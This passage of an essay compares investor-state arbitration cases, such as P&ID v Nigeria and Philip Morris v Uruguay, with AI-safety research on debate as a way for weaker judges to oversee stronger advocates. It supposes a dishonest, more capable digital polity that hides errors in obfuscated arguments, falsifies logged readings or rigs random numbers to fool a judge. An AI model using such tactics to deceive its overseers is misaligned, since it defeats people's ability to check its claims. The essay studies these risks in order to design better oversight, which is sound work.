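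Poorer states seem to lose investor-state arbitrations more often, though the question isn't settled. UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) found that about 55% of the cases filed in 2024 were against developing countries, and that investors from developed countries brought about 80% of the total, but these figures don't measure who wins. To find out whether poverty itself makes a state lose, researchers have to allow for the possibility that poorer states have weaker institutions and break more promises. Susan Franck's *Development and Outcomes of Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2009) found no reliable link between a state's level of development and the result, but it covered only a small set of early awards. With many more cases, Behn, Berge and Langford's *Poor States or Poor Governance?* (2018) found that poorer states did lose more often, and that differences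 in democratic governance didn't account for this. The later result deserves more weight, but no statistical control can show how strong each state's case was.

### Who is the repeat player?

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American law professor Marc Galanter argued that some litigants have a lasting advantage even when judges are fair. He contrasted repeat players, such as an insurance company that fights thousands of similar claims, with people who go to court once, such as an injured driver. The insurer can write its contracts with the next dispute in mind. It keeps specialists on hand, knows the court's staff and can lose any single case without serious harm.

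The insurer can also shape the rules by settling cases that look likely to set a bad precedent for it and fighting those that look likely to set a good one. The driver takes the settlement because he or she has no reason to care about future cases. After enough years, the precedents favour the insurer even though no judge was biased.

In investor-state arbitration, often neither party is a repeat player. Most investors sue once, and a state that has never faced a claim is about as inexperienced as the injured driver. Some states have much more experience. Argentina, Spain and Venezuela have each faced more than fifty treaty claims. States also write the treaties, so they can shape the rules in a way that investors cannot. But Galanter's repeat player has little at stake in any one case, unlike a government facing a claim for billions.

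The same law firms, expert witnesses, funders and arbitrators return year after year. HSF Kramer reports that only 8% of ICSID's appointments in the year to June 2026 went to first-time appointees. Langford, Behn and Lie (2017), in *The Revolving Door in International Investment Arbitration*, found that in almost half of cases at least one arbitrator was working as a lawyer in another case at the same time. Both sides can hire from this group, so a state that hires well can gain some of the advantages of a repeat player.

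Two neighbouring polities would both be repeat players, since they would meet in every case. The digital polity would probably benefit more, because human lawyers retire and files go missing, while a digital advocate, or a copy of one, could remember every case since the treaty began. The digital polity could also work out which disputes to settle quietly. If it expected to lose the electricity case, it might pay the state to settle and wait for a better case in which to argue about what a forecast has to contain.

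### Nigeria and the gas plant that nobody built

In January 2010 Nigeria signed a 20-page contract with Process and Industrial Developments (P&ID), a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and co-founded by two Irish businessmen, Michael Quinn and Brendan Cahill. Nigeria would supply gas for at least 20 years, and P&ID would build a plant to process it, keep the valuable liquids and return the rest for power stations. P&ID never built the plant, and Nigeria never supplied any gas. P&ID began an arbitration in 2012 and claimed 20 years of lost profits.

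Nigeria's dispute with Process & Industrial Developments ended in open court, so we know far more than usual about what each side did. After an eight-week hearing, Knowles (2023) reviewed the whole dispute in the English High Court judgment *The Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd*. The claim rested on a contract, and UNCTAD (2025) leaves such cases out of its count of treaty disputes.

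Nigeria defended itself badly. Its ministries and state oil company argued for years over who should pay the lawyers. It missed the September 2014 deadline for its defence and filed one the following February. The hearing on liability lasted half a day, and Nigeria's leading lawyer had landed that morning. P&ID's case rested on a written statement by Quinn, who had died by then and could not be cross-examined. Nigeria had sent the tribunal a list of six points it disputed in the statement, but the list left out the passages the tribunal relied on.

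The hearing on damages also went badly for Nigeria. P&ID's experts wrote an 85-page report and later added 35 pages. Nigeria hired its experts late, and their final report was 26 pages long. Nigeria's experts assumed that militant attacks would shut the plant half the time, but gave no evidence of attacks in that region. Nigeria's new lead lawyer failed to put important points to P&ID's experts.

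The majority also used one of Nigeria's own arguments against it. Money due in 20 years is worth less than the same amount today, so the tribunal had to discount P&ID's future profits. Nigeria asked for a rate of 7% a year to reflect the risk of investing there, but the majority chose 2.65%. If the profits had been the same every year, Nigeria's rate would have cut the award by about 30%, or $2 billion. But the majority then relied on Nigeria's reasons for 7% when it set the interest on the unpaid damages. The interest came to about $460 million a year.

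In January 2017 the tribunal ordered Nigeria to pay $6.6 billion, over the dissent of the arbitrator Nigeria had chosen. By 2023 interest had raised the debt above $11 billion. Less than two years before the award, P&ID had offered to settle for $850 million, but Nigeria's outgoing president left the decision to his successor.

The tribunal did not know that P&ID had bribed Grace Taiga, the ministry's legal adviser. P&ID paid her $5,000 just before the contract and £5,000 shortly after it. During the arbitration it sent her and her daughter about $4,900 more, which Knowles found was meant to keep her quiet. In his statement, Quinn claimed to explain how the contract came about but left out the bribes. He also lied that the finance was in place and that 90% of the engineering designs were finished. Knowles didn't rest his decision on those lies because Nigeria had already disputed both points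 to some extent in the arbitration.

P&ID also received more than 40 of Nigeria's internal legal documents during the arbitration and kept them. In November 2014, when its own settlement offer stood at $1.5 billion, it obtained a report in which Nigeria's team recommended settling for $1.1 billion. The documents also let P&ID check that Nigeria still didn't know about the bribes. Nobody has established who leaked them. Nigeria accused its own former lawyers of taking bribes from P&ID, but the judge found this unproven. He also rejected Nigeria's claim that the contract had been a sham from the start.

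The judge held that P&ID had obtained the awards by fraud, through the false statement, the continuing bribes and the documents it kept, and he set the awards aside in December 2023. Nigeria had come close to losing. It applied almost three years after the final award, when the normal time limit for a challenge was 28 days. It needed a New York court to order banks to release payment records, and it learned of the leaked documents only in 2021, when P&ID's lawyers at the time disclosed them. The judge stressed that the case could easily have gone the other way if P&ID's lawyer had drafted Quinn's statement a little more cautiously and P&ID hadn't kept the documents.

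P&ID was the stronger side in the arbitration, but Nigeria escaped because P&ID was careless. This is worrying for a dispute with a digital polity, because a dishonest party with far better judgment would presumably leave out the false sentence and make do without the documents.

English law gave Nigeria a remedy for fraud but would have given it none for its poor defence. P&ID's lawyer said at the trial that a party that chooses arbitration has to live with the result if its honest lawyer makes a mess of the case. The judge agreed that this was the law, but doubted whether it suited cases where a material share of a country's budget was at stake. He thought Nigeria would have been in trouble even if P&ID had behaved honestly. Superior argument isn't fraud either, so a court with these powers could do nothing for a state that lost because a digital polity out-argued it.

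The tribunal included a former judge of Britain's highest court. Knowles did not doubt its experience, but he called the arbitration "a shell that got nowhere near the truth". He asked whether arbitrators should step in when one side's lawyers plainly aren't getting instructions or asking the necessary questions, and whether cases involving states should be more open, so that the press and public can notice when something is wrong. He also noted that the truth emerged only because courts had forced people to hand over documents. In the electricity case, the equivalent documents would be the digital polity's logs, and an order to produce them would be of limited use unless the forum could read them.

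Nigeria was also much richer than P&ID, which had no obvious assets and few employees of its own. But P&ID had a single aim, capable lawyers and access to Nigeria's documents, while Nigeria had trouble getting its own departments to answer letters. A human government could lose in the same way even if it had every resource it needed.

### Uruguay and the cigarette packets

Uruguay won against a much richer opponent, the tobacco group Philip Morris, whose annual sales were larger than Uruguay's economy. In 2010 Philip Morris companies brought an ICSID claim under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. They objected to a rule that allowed only one version of each cigarette brand, and to another that required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of the packet. Uruguay's government at first considered softening the rules. Then the foundation of Michael Bloomberg, New York's mayor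 at the time, offered to help pay for the defence, and Uruguay hired an American law firm with long experience of representing states.

In July 2016 the tribunal rejected every claim, although one arbitrator disagreed in part. Philip Morris had spent roughly $17 million and Uruguay roughly $10 million, and the tribunal ordered the companies to pay $7 million of Uruguay's costs. Uruguay needed only enough money to present its case properly, which is about what equality of arms requires.

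One victory can't show that the funding decided the result. Uruguay had a strong case on the facts, and the World Health Organization filed a brief supporting the country's rules. The funding probably mattered most in 2010, when Uruguay's alternative was to back down, which might have ended the case before any award.

The companies claimed about $22 million, less than the two sides together spent on the case. Other governments were considering similar laws and watching what happened to Uruguay, so the case makes more sense as an example of Galanter's playing for the rules than as an attempt to win compensation.

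### Remedies on offer in 2026

Commercial funders can pay for a case in return for a share of the winnings. This mostly helps claimants, because a state that successfully defends itself has no winnings to share and recovers only some of its costs. Uruguay therefore needed a philanthropist to help pay for its defence. P&ID, as a claimant, attracted a commercial investor in 2017, when a company linked to the investment fund VR bought a quarter of its shares, with a majority of the votes, for $22.5 million and put up another $22.5 million to enforce the award. A quarter of the $6.6 billion award was $1.65 billion, so the $45 million investment would be profitable on average if the chance of collecting the full sum was better than about 3%.

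Since 2022, ICSID's rules have required parties to disclose third-party funding. HSF Kramer reports disclosures in 12% of new cases, or about seven, in the year to June 2026. IISD reports that negotiators at UNCITRAL reached a compromise on disclosure in early 2026 but did not take up more ambitious regulation. Disclosure lets a tribunal check whether an arbitrator has links with the funder, but it does not help the other side pay for lawyers.

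A tribunal can also order security for costs, which requires a claimant to set money aside in case it loses and has to pay the state's legal bill. In 2014 an ICSID tribunal ordered an American oil company that was suing Saint Lucia, a Caribbean island state, to provide $750,000. The company had outside funding and had failed to pay costs in earlier cases. It didn't provide the money, and the tribunal ended the case. Security for costs protects a small state from winning and being left with the bill, but it can also shut out an honest claimant who has no money, possibly because the state took it.

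Poorer states may get more from the Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution, which would give them legal advice and support in their cases. The idea comes from a centre in Geneva that has provided developing countries with low-cost lawyers in WTO disputes since 2001. Galanter would probably have approved, since he had less faith in changing the rules than in organising occasional litigants to act like repeat players. By working on many states' cases, the centre's staff would learn from mistakes in earlier cases and could use that experience in later ones.

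The centre doesn't exist yet. Governments settled most of its founding statute in 2024, but before the 2026 session they still had to decide its location and the contributions needed for it to start, according to UNCITRAL (2026). They finalised the draft in July 2026, according to the UN Information Service's *UNCITRAL advances dispute settlement and digital trade work at its 59th session*. UNCITRAL expected the UN General Assembly's legal committee to consider it between October and December. A temporary secretariat would rely on voluntary contributions until the centre opens, which isn't very secure funding. Such a centre would not have rescued Nigeria on its own, because Nigeria already had some good advice, including repeated pleas to hire experts in time, and didn't act on it.

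A standing court would change more, because permanent judges would replace arbitrators whom the parties pick for a single case, and an appeal court might be able to correct serious mistakes that annulment committees now cannot. The standing court might also draw its judges from more parts of the world. HSF Kramer notes that states in Sub-Saharan Africa were respondents in 20% of ICSID's new cases in the latest year, but the region supplied only 3% of appointments.

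*Progress of ISDS Reform*, from the research centre ICLRC, describes a March 2026 session on draft statutes for a permanent tribunal and appellate tribunal. The reform is planned to finish in 2027, ten years after it began. States would still have to join, and a powerful member might block appointments, as the United States did at the WTO.

### Why the comparison goes only so far

Everyone in these cases was human, and both sides' lawyers came from the same profession. Bloomberg's money helped Uruguay because it could buy legal help roughly as good as Philip Morris had. If a digital polity is far more intelligent than any human, a state can't hire a human lawyer to match it at any price. The state might be able to use its own AI, if it can get one that is good enough and trust it, but it would then depend on the AI's maker. The remedies available in 2026 mostly involve moving money, so they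 would do little about a gap in intelligence.

Nigeria and P&ID also had the same amount of time, since each month added by Nigeria's repeated requests for extensions was available to both. Whether delay would help or hurt a party that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent is a separate question.

Power was divided more evenly in these cases than it appeared in the hearings. Investors may argue better, but states have police, tax inspectors and the power to change the law, and the mine or factory is usually on their territory. Investment treaties exist partly to protect investors from this power. Nigeria saved its case by using this power to detain Taiga in September 2019, when its financial crimes agency first learned of the bribes from her statement. A human state couldn't arrest a witness who lived on the digital polity's servers. Unlike P&ID, the digital polity might control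 the territory where the evidence is as well as argue better.

The biggest difference between Nigeria's case and the electricity case may be the judge. The arbitrators in Nigeria's case were at least as able as P&ID's lawyers. When Nigeria's lawyer failed to ask an expert the obvious question, they could have asked it themselves, and Knowles thought they should have done more of this. But a judge can make up for a weak advocate only by noticing what the advocate missed, and a human judge in the electricity case might miss it too.

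## Can a judge in theory decide correctly between cleverer advocates?

A judge who can't spot what the advocates leave out has to decide based on what they choose to show. Economists and computer scientists have both studied how often such a judge can still be right. The economists assume a judge who reasons perfectly but lacks information, while the computer scientists assume one who can look at anything but has no time to do the calculations. A human judge in the electricity case would have both problems.

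### One advocate, then two

*Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, begins with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants like this one are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which tests to order, but must report the result truthfully.

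A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions for every 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate one that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, sees that a flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as not, and convicts all 60. The judge is wrong about 30 people, just as if there had been no investigation and everyone had been acquitted, but the errors now send innocent people to prison instead of letting guilty people go free.

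The prosecutor gained purely from choosing what to investigate, since nobody lied or reasoned badly. A stricter standard of proof limits the gain. If the prior chance of guilt is p and the judge convicts at probability t or above, the prosecutor can get a conviction rate of p/t. A judge who insisted on 90% would convict only 33 in 100 defendants, about three of them innocent. But common-law courts decide civil claims on the balance of probabilities, which is close to the 50% standard. If the digital polity designed the only audit of its logs, it could have a 60% chance of winning even when the chance that it was in the right was only 30%.

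This strategy fails if the opponent can order its own tests. The blunt test leaves each flagged defendant with exactly even odds of being guilty, so the defence needs only a little more evidence of innocence to win an acquittal.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied advocates who already have the evidence and can withhold facts but can't invent them. A single advocate is enough if the judge assumes the worst about anything missing. If a seller says only that a machine passed at least three of its ten safety tests, the buyer should assume that it passed exactly three, so a seller whose machine passed eight will say so. This works only if the judge knows what the advocate wants and what it could have shown. A judge who knows neither can still decide correctly if, for every wrong decision, some party would prefer the right one and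 can prove the facts that support it. The state would want to expose false forecasts, but it couldn't prove them false without readable logs.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Hyun Song Shin compared this adversarial system with an inquisitorial one, where the arbitrator investigates alone. He found that the adversarial system does better even if the arbitrator is as well informed as the parties are on average, because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party with better access to the evidence.

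An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose honest and false forecasts are equally likely at the outset. If the forecasts were honest, the digital polity has a 90% chance of finding proof in its own logs. If they were false, the state has a 20% chance of finding proof. Neither side produces proof in 5% of all cases where the forecasts were honest and 40% of all cases where they were false, so when both are silent, the forecasts are eight times as likely to be false as honest. A judge who rules against the polity whenever both sides are silent is wrong in 5% of cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone, with a 55% chance of finding the truth, and otherwise guesses is wrong in 22.5%.

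This is encouraging for the weaker side, since the judge need not be especially clever to draw an inference from silence. But all three models assume that the judge understands whatever evidence the parties produce. A digital polity could comply fully by handing over a billion log entries that the judge might not be able to understand.

### Checking one step in a million

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to make 8,633, but could check in a minute that 89 × 97 works. When a judge can check an answer like this, the judge can accept it from a very clever advocate without trusting the advocate.

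A long calculation usually has no such short proof. But if two parties disagree about its result, a judge can find the mistake without repeating the whole calculation. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum describe how in *Refereed Delegation of Computation* (2013). Their judge is a customer with a weak computer who sends the same job to several powerful servers and gets different answers back. As long as at least one server is honest, the customer can tell which answer is right.

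Suppose the calculation has 1,048,576 steps. Two parties agree on the program and the starting data but disagree about the result. The judge asks each of them what the computer's memory contained after step 524,288. If their answers match, they first diverge in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The judge then asks about the midpoint of that half, and so on. Ten rounds narrow the dispute to 1,024 steps, and 20 rounds to one. The parties now agree on the memory's contents just before that step and disagree about them just after. The judge carries out the step, which may be as simple as adding two numbers, and rules against whoever got it wrong. If the memory is too large to send, the parties can send a short digital fingerprint of it, which would change if anyone altered the contents.

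This is called bisection. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a trillion steps take 40 rounds. Cleverness doesn't help at the last step, because the judge can check a sum like 17 + 5 = 22. An honest party must be able to run the calculation, but it can otherwise be slower and less eloquent than its opponent.

In the electricity case, suppose the treaty requires the digital polity to forecast demand by running an agreed program on its meter readings. The polity forecast 900 megawatts for a January evening, and the state says the program should have given 700. If both sides agree on the readings, a human engineer could settle the dispute in an afternoon.

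Bisection fails if the polity invented the readings but calculated correctly from them, because there is no wrong step to find. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can reveal the coin. The polity could deposit a fingerprint of its readings with a third party every hour, which would stop it from rewriting them later, but it could still record false readings.

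Randomness is another problem, because forecasting programs often use random numbers to simulate many possible days of weather. A dishonest party could pick numbers that made each step look plausible but the overall result extremely improbable, as Irving and colleagues note of simulations in general. The treaty would have to fix the source of the random numbers in advance.

### What debate can decide

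Irving and colleagues wanted a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In their debate method, two AI advocates take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. They compare it to the board game Go. An amateur can't tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can have two copies of the program play on from there and see who wins. The quality of the move depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but one well-played game is good evidence about the whole tree.

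They also give a mathematical result. Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by the resources needed to solve them. In the table, "quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

| What the judge hears | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Those the judge can work out quickly alone | P |
| One advocate, who offers a proof | Those where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check | NP |
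| Two advocates, who make one statement each | Those where a "yes" has a proof that survives every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| Two advocates, who may make more statements as questions get longer | Those a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a quick judge before whom perfect play by both advocates leads to the right answer. Some of these problems would probably take a computer longer than the age of the universe to solve alone. (Almost all computer scientists think that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.)

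Suppose, for example, that an advocate claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The opponent asks how many of them are below 500,000. The true figures are 41,538 in the lower half and 36,960 in the upper half, so the advocate must give a false figure for at least one half. The opponent says which half is wrong, and they keep splitting the wrong half in the same way until one number is left. The judge has to check that each pair of figures adds up and test whether the last number is prime.

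The opponent, however, has to know which half is wrong, and the theorem assumes both advocates have unlimited computing power to work that out. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as only analogies. Their practical hope depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and experiments have to test that claim.

A court also differs from their debate in two ways. In the debate, the advocates may choose which answer to defend, even the same one, so nobody has to argue for a falsehood, whereas the advocates in the electricity case have no such choice. The theorem still holds, since an honest advocate who plays perfectly wins anyway. The second difference is harder to accommodate. A debater loses as soon as the opponent refutes one of its points, even if the others stand, but lawyers routinely offer several independent arguments in the hope that one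 succeeds. A forum could reasonably apply the debaters' rule to a technical question, such as what the program should have output, but applying it to a whole case would be harsh.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem they found when testing debate with human advocates and judges on physics questions. A dishonest advocate could often build arguments that were certainly wrong somewhere but whose errors neither side could find. They called these obfuscated arguments.

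Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a code-breaking challenge. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest advocate arguing that it is prime picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above X. One of these claims must be false. But an honest opponent who could reliably say which one could also factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that. Splitting each claim into smaller ranges doesn't help.

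The dishonest advocate can also make the same complaint about an honest argument, insisting that it contains an error somewhere. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, and the dishonest one has a single false step. A judge who checks 20 random steps in each argument will miss the false step 98% of the time, and will then have seen only correct steps in both.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust the RSA argument in particular, but they worry more about the physics arguments, which look just like honest ones. An advocate builds a physics argument of this kind by picking a plausible sub-claim that would probably be true if the advocate's answer were right and has an even chance of being true otherwise, arguing that it supports the answer, and repeating this many times. By the end, either the answer is true or the advocate has collected enough false premises to support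 almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the advocates have only realistic computing power, the judge can trust only answers to questions in a class called MA. These are roughly the questions in NP, plus those whose proofs the judge may need to test with random spot checks. This limit removes most of the benefit that the second advocate seemed to add.

The digital polity could use this strategy, and bisection wouldn't help the state. Suppose the treaty requires only "careful" forecasts, with no agreed program. The polity defends its figure of 900 megawatts by adding up 50,000 estimates, one for each cluster of servers. The state knows that the total is too high, because the cables to the polity can't carry 900 megawatts, but it can't say which estimates are wrong. Here the state can at least make a short argument about the cables. Without such an argument, it could offer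 the forum only a vague complaint against the polity's detailed account.

### Replies to the problem

One reply, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make one advocate write out its complete reasoning in steps small enough for a human to judge. The other advocate reads it and names a bad step, and the judge checks that step. An advocate can no longer hide an impossible calculation inside a short sub-claim. The honest side needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the problem. In the paper's example, an AI system drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions, and a person would read a fixed number of sentences however long the contract was.

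This works only if there is a complete argument that careful people could check, given enough time. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often rightly confident of things they couldn't justify to a layperson with such an argument. For example, a grid engineer who has seen hundreds of forecasts may know from that experience that one is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate meant to keep the arguments short. One advocate, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part until a human judges the last one. If one part in ten is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give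 each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is far off, so it gains very little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

The guarantee holds only if an honest prover can answer every part correctly and the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't change it much. An honest prover whose only arguments are unstable will lose. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, which suits the training of AI systems but would give little assurance to a state with one important case. The theory is still being revised, and the main theorem originally contained an error, which three of the authors found and corrected in the version of July 2026.

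Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtained a guarantee for each individual question. They imagine an advocate, Alice, who claims that most published papers support some assumption. If she says that two-thirds of them do, but the majority doesn't, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks a paper at random from her two-thirds and has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. If she claims instead that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single false one could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob can therefore object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

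Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If each part of an argument rests on further parts, through d layers, following one random path to the bottom has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching a false claim. With ρ = 4 and three layers, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Each repetition ends with one human judgment, whereas checking everything would take almost a million judgments if every claim had 99 parts. Li and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments and can't examine the reasoning that produces them.

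An argument that needs all n of its parts to be true has a sensitivity of ρ = n. An ordinary legal claim with four elements, such as duty, breach, causation and loss, has a manageable sensitivity of 4 at the top level. An argument that fails if any one of 50,000 log entries is wrong has a sensitivity of 50,000. A forum that refused to hear such arguments would protect the state from obfuscation, but it would also reject an honest digital polity whose true explanation was a long chain.

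Human time looks like less of an obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate is efficient with your time* that a judge has to read at most 23 binary digits of a debate about a calculation with 1,048,576 simple steps. One advocate writes down the result of every step, and the other gives the number of a step that is wrong, which takes 20 digits. The judge reads those digits, the recorded result of that step and the two values that went into it. For any question that depends on all of its data, the judge has to read at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of digits of data, or about 20 digits for a million. These results again assume advocates with unlimited computing power, and reading 23 digits is much easier than making 23 rulings on whether something was careful.

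*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies proofs in which a judge questions a single untrusted advocate, rather than two, about a calculation that draws on human judgments. Such proofs could help a state that has no advocate good enough to send. But according to Li and colleagues, recent proofs of this kind need either a result that would survive errors in a small share of the judgments, or judgments with a special algebraic structure.

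### How able must the honest side be?

A much weaker party can meet some of the requirements for all of this to work, and equality between the parties is not one of them.

| Procedure | What an honest party needs in order to refute a false claim |
|---|---|
| Bisection | Enough computing power to run the disputed calculation |
| Debate as first proposed | The ability to find the false part every time, however hard that is |
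| Doubly-efficient debate | The time to read a complete argument, and the skill to recognise a bad step |
| Prover-estimator debate | More computing power than the opponent, and access to its strategy |
| Random sampling (Li and colleagues) | A good enough grasp of the argument's structure to know what to sample |

Prover-estimator debate suits the state worst. The proof constructs the honest estimator by repeatedly consulting the prover's strategy, which is natural in a laboratory where both advocates are copies of one AI system. To do the same, the state would need something like its own copy of the digital polity's advocate. Random sampling suits the state best, since Bob never has to know which of Alice's claims are false. Making a true claim is still harder than refuting a false one, because an honest Alice has to correctly answer every sub-question her argument raises.

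In early experiments, the opponent's ability mattered. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debate made human judges more accurate.

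More basically, computing power may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think that an advanced AI's advantage over people will probably come less from raw computation than from having learned things about the world that people haven't. If the digital polity's forecasts came from patterns it had learned over centuries of its own thinking time, the state could rerun the program and confirm every step without finding out whether the patterns were real.

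### Questions with nothing to check

The judge doesn't always have to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a very long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Suppose both sides accept that one object is the "left adjoint" of another, that the second object is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a left adjoint is can still see that the first object is unique, because the step is valid whatever the words mean.

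Legal questions are often the other way round, since everyone knows the words and the difficulty is what they cover. The electricity case contains questions of both kinds:

- Did the program turn these readings into 900 megawatts? Bisection can settle this.
- Were the readings genuine? This depends on whether anyone sealed or copied them at the time.
- Did the polity know that its forecast was too high? The logs may contain a memo that says so. If they don't, the forum has to infer what a mind unlike any judge's believed.
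- Was a 40-hour cut a reasonable response? There may be no fact that settles this.
- Does a treaty exception for "emergencies" cover a cold winter that everyone expected? The parties may never have thought about it.

The mathematical models can handle questions like the last two only by changing what counts as correct. Doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate both treat human judgment as an oracle, a source whose answer is right by definition. These methods can help a judge reach the conclusion they would have reached after examining everything at enormous length. This is useful, but it doesn't protect against a judge whose idea of what is reasonable is biased against digital minds or depends on which advocate spoke last.

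The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Hard Cases* (1975) that even the most difficult legal disputes usually have a right answer. Even if he was correct, the judge would still need to recognise the right answer to each of the smallest sub-questions, and the parties would have to agree beforehand on how to combine those answers. Estimates for 50,000 server clusters can be added together, but there is no comparable way to combine the severity of the weather, the warning given and the harm done into a finding that a power cut was reasonable.

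The two polities could move some questions across this line when they draft the treaty. If the treaty lets the state cut supply "in an emergency", the parties can argue about what counts as one. If it instead lets the state cut supply when the grid's frequency stays below 49.5 hertz for ten minutes, a meter can record the frequency and a judge can check it. But a precise rule covers only what its drafters foresaw, and the stronger side is more likely to find the gaps. A digital polity could keep demand just low enough to hold the frequency at 49.6 hertz for a week, and the state would then have to ask the judges to consider the treaty's purpose.

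## How well do judges do in experiments with stronger AI advocates?

The theorems about debate assume advocates who never miss a flaw and a judge who gets every small question right. Experiments use real advocates and judges. Researchers pick questions with known answers, have a capable AI system argue for both the right answer and a wrong one, and count how often a less capable judge, human or AI, chooses correctly. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate, who may be defending the wrong answer.

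Early results depended on what the judge could see. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, short debates about a reading passage did not help judges in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the advocates could read a text that the judge could not. When the judge could see everything, debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Almost any judge would benefit from an advocate who can quote a hidden text, so the successes are weak evidence that debate would help a judge who has all the digital polity's logs but can't understand them.

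### People judging an AI debate

For their experiments, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Each judge saw two statements, one true and one false, picked one, read a debate about them and picked again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

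Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is consistent with 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 after it. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, but the judges became more confident.

Debate improved judges' accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but from a low base. After debate, judges gave 53 right answers out of 92, and litigants would soon stop using a court with that 42% error rate. Tossing a coin would give the right answer about 50% of the time, and would match or beat the judges' score about one time in eleven. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs than that it makes judges reliable.

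More confident judges were right more often. Of all the judges who read a debate on the question they had to answer, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A forum must still resolve the cases in which its judges feel unsure, but it can have a rule for them, such as dismissing the claim. Given the results under consultancy, it should be wary of a judge's confidence when the judge has heard only one side.

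### Voting and talking

Most international tribunals have several members, so Carro and colleagues also looked at groups. In one experiment, two to four people read the debate, gave their answers, and then discussed the question for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. In another, one person discussed it with two AI systems, each arguing for one of the statements. The researchers also combined individual answers into votes.

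| How the judges decided | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| People who then talked to each other | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person who then talked to two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment. Strangers talking for ten minutes are very different from judges who work on a case for months, but the result is a reason not to assume that discussion improves a verdict. Weighting votes by confidence worked best, but only slightly. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, which would mean that weighted voting got 47 right and a plain majority got 45.

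Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. The researchers instructed copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to start with either a true or a false belief, and put them in panels of three. When a panel had to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time, and judges in the majority 5%. Even when the panel didn't have to agree, a judge who was alone in being right changed its answer more often than one who was alone in being wrong (26% against 18%).

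Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear whether the variety of models or of personalities helped. An easy precaution for any panel would be to have each judge record a vote before discussion starts.

### AI judges and their critics

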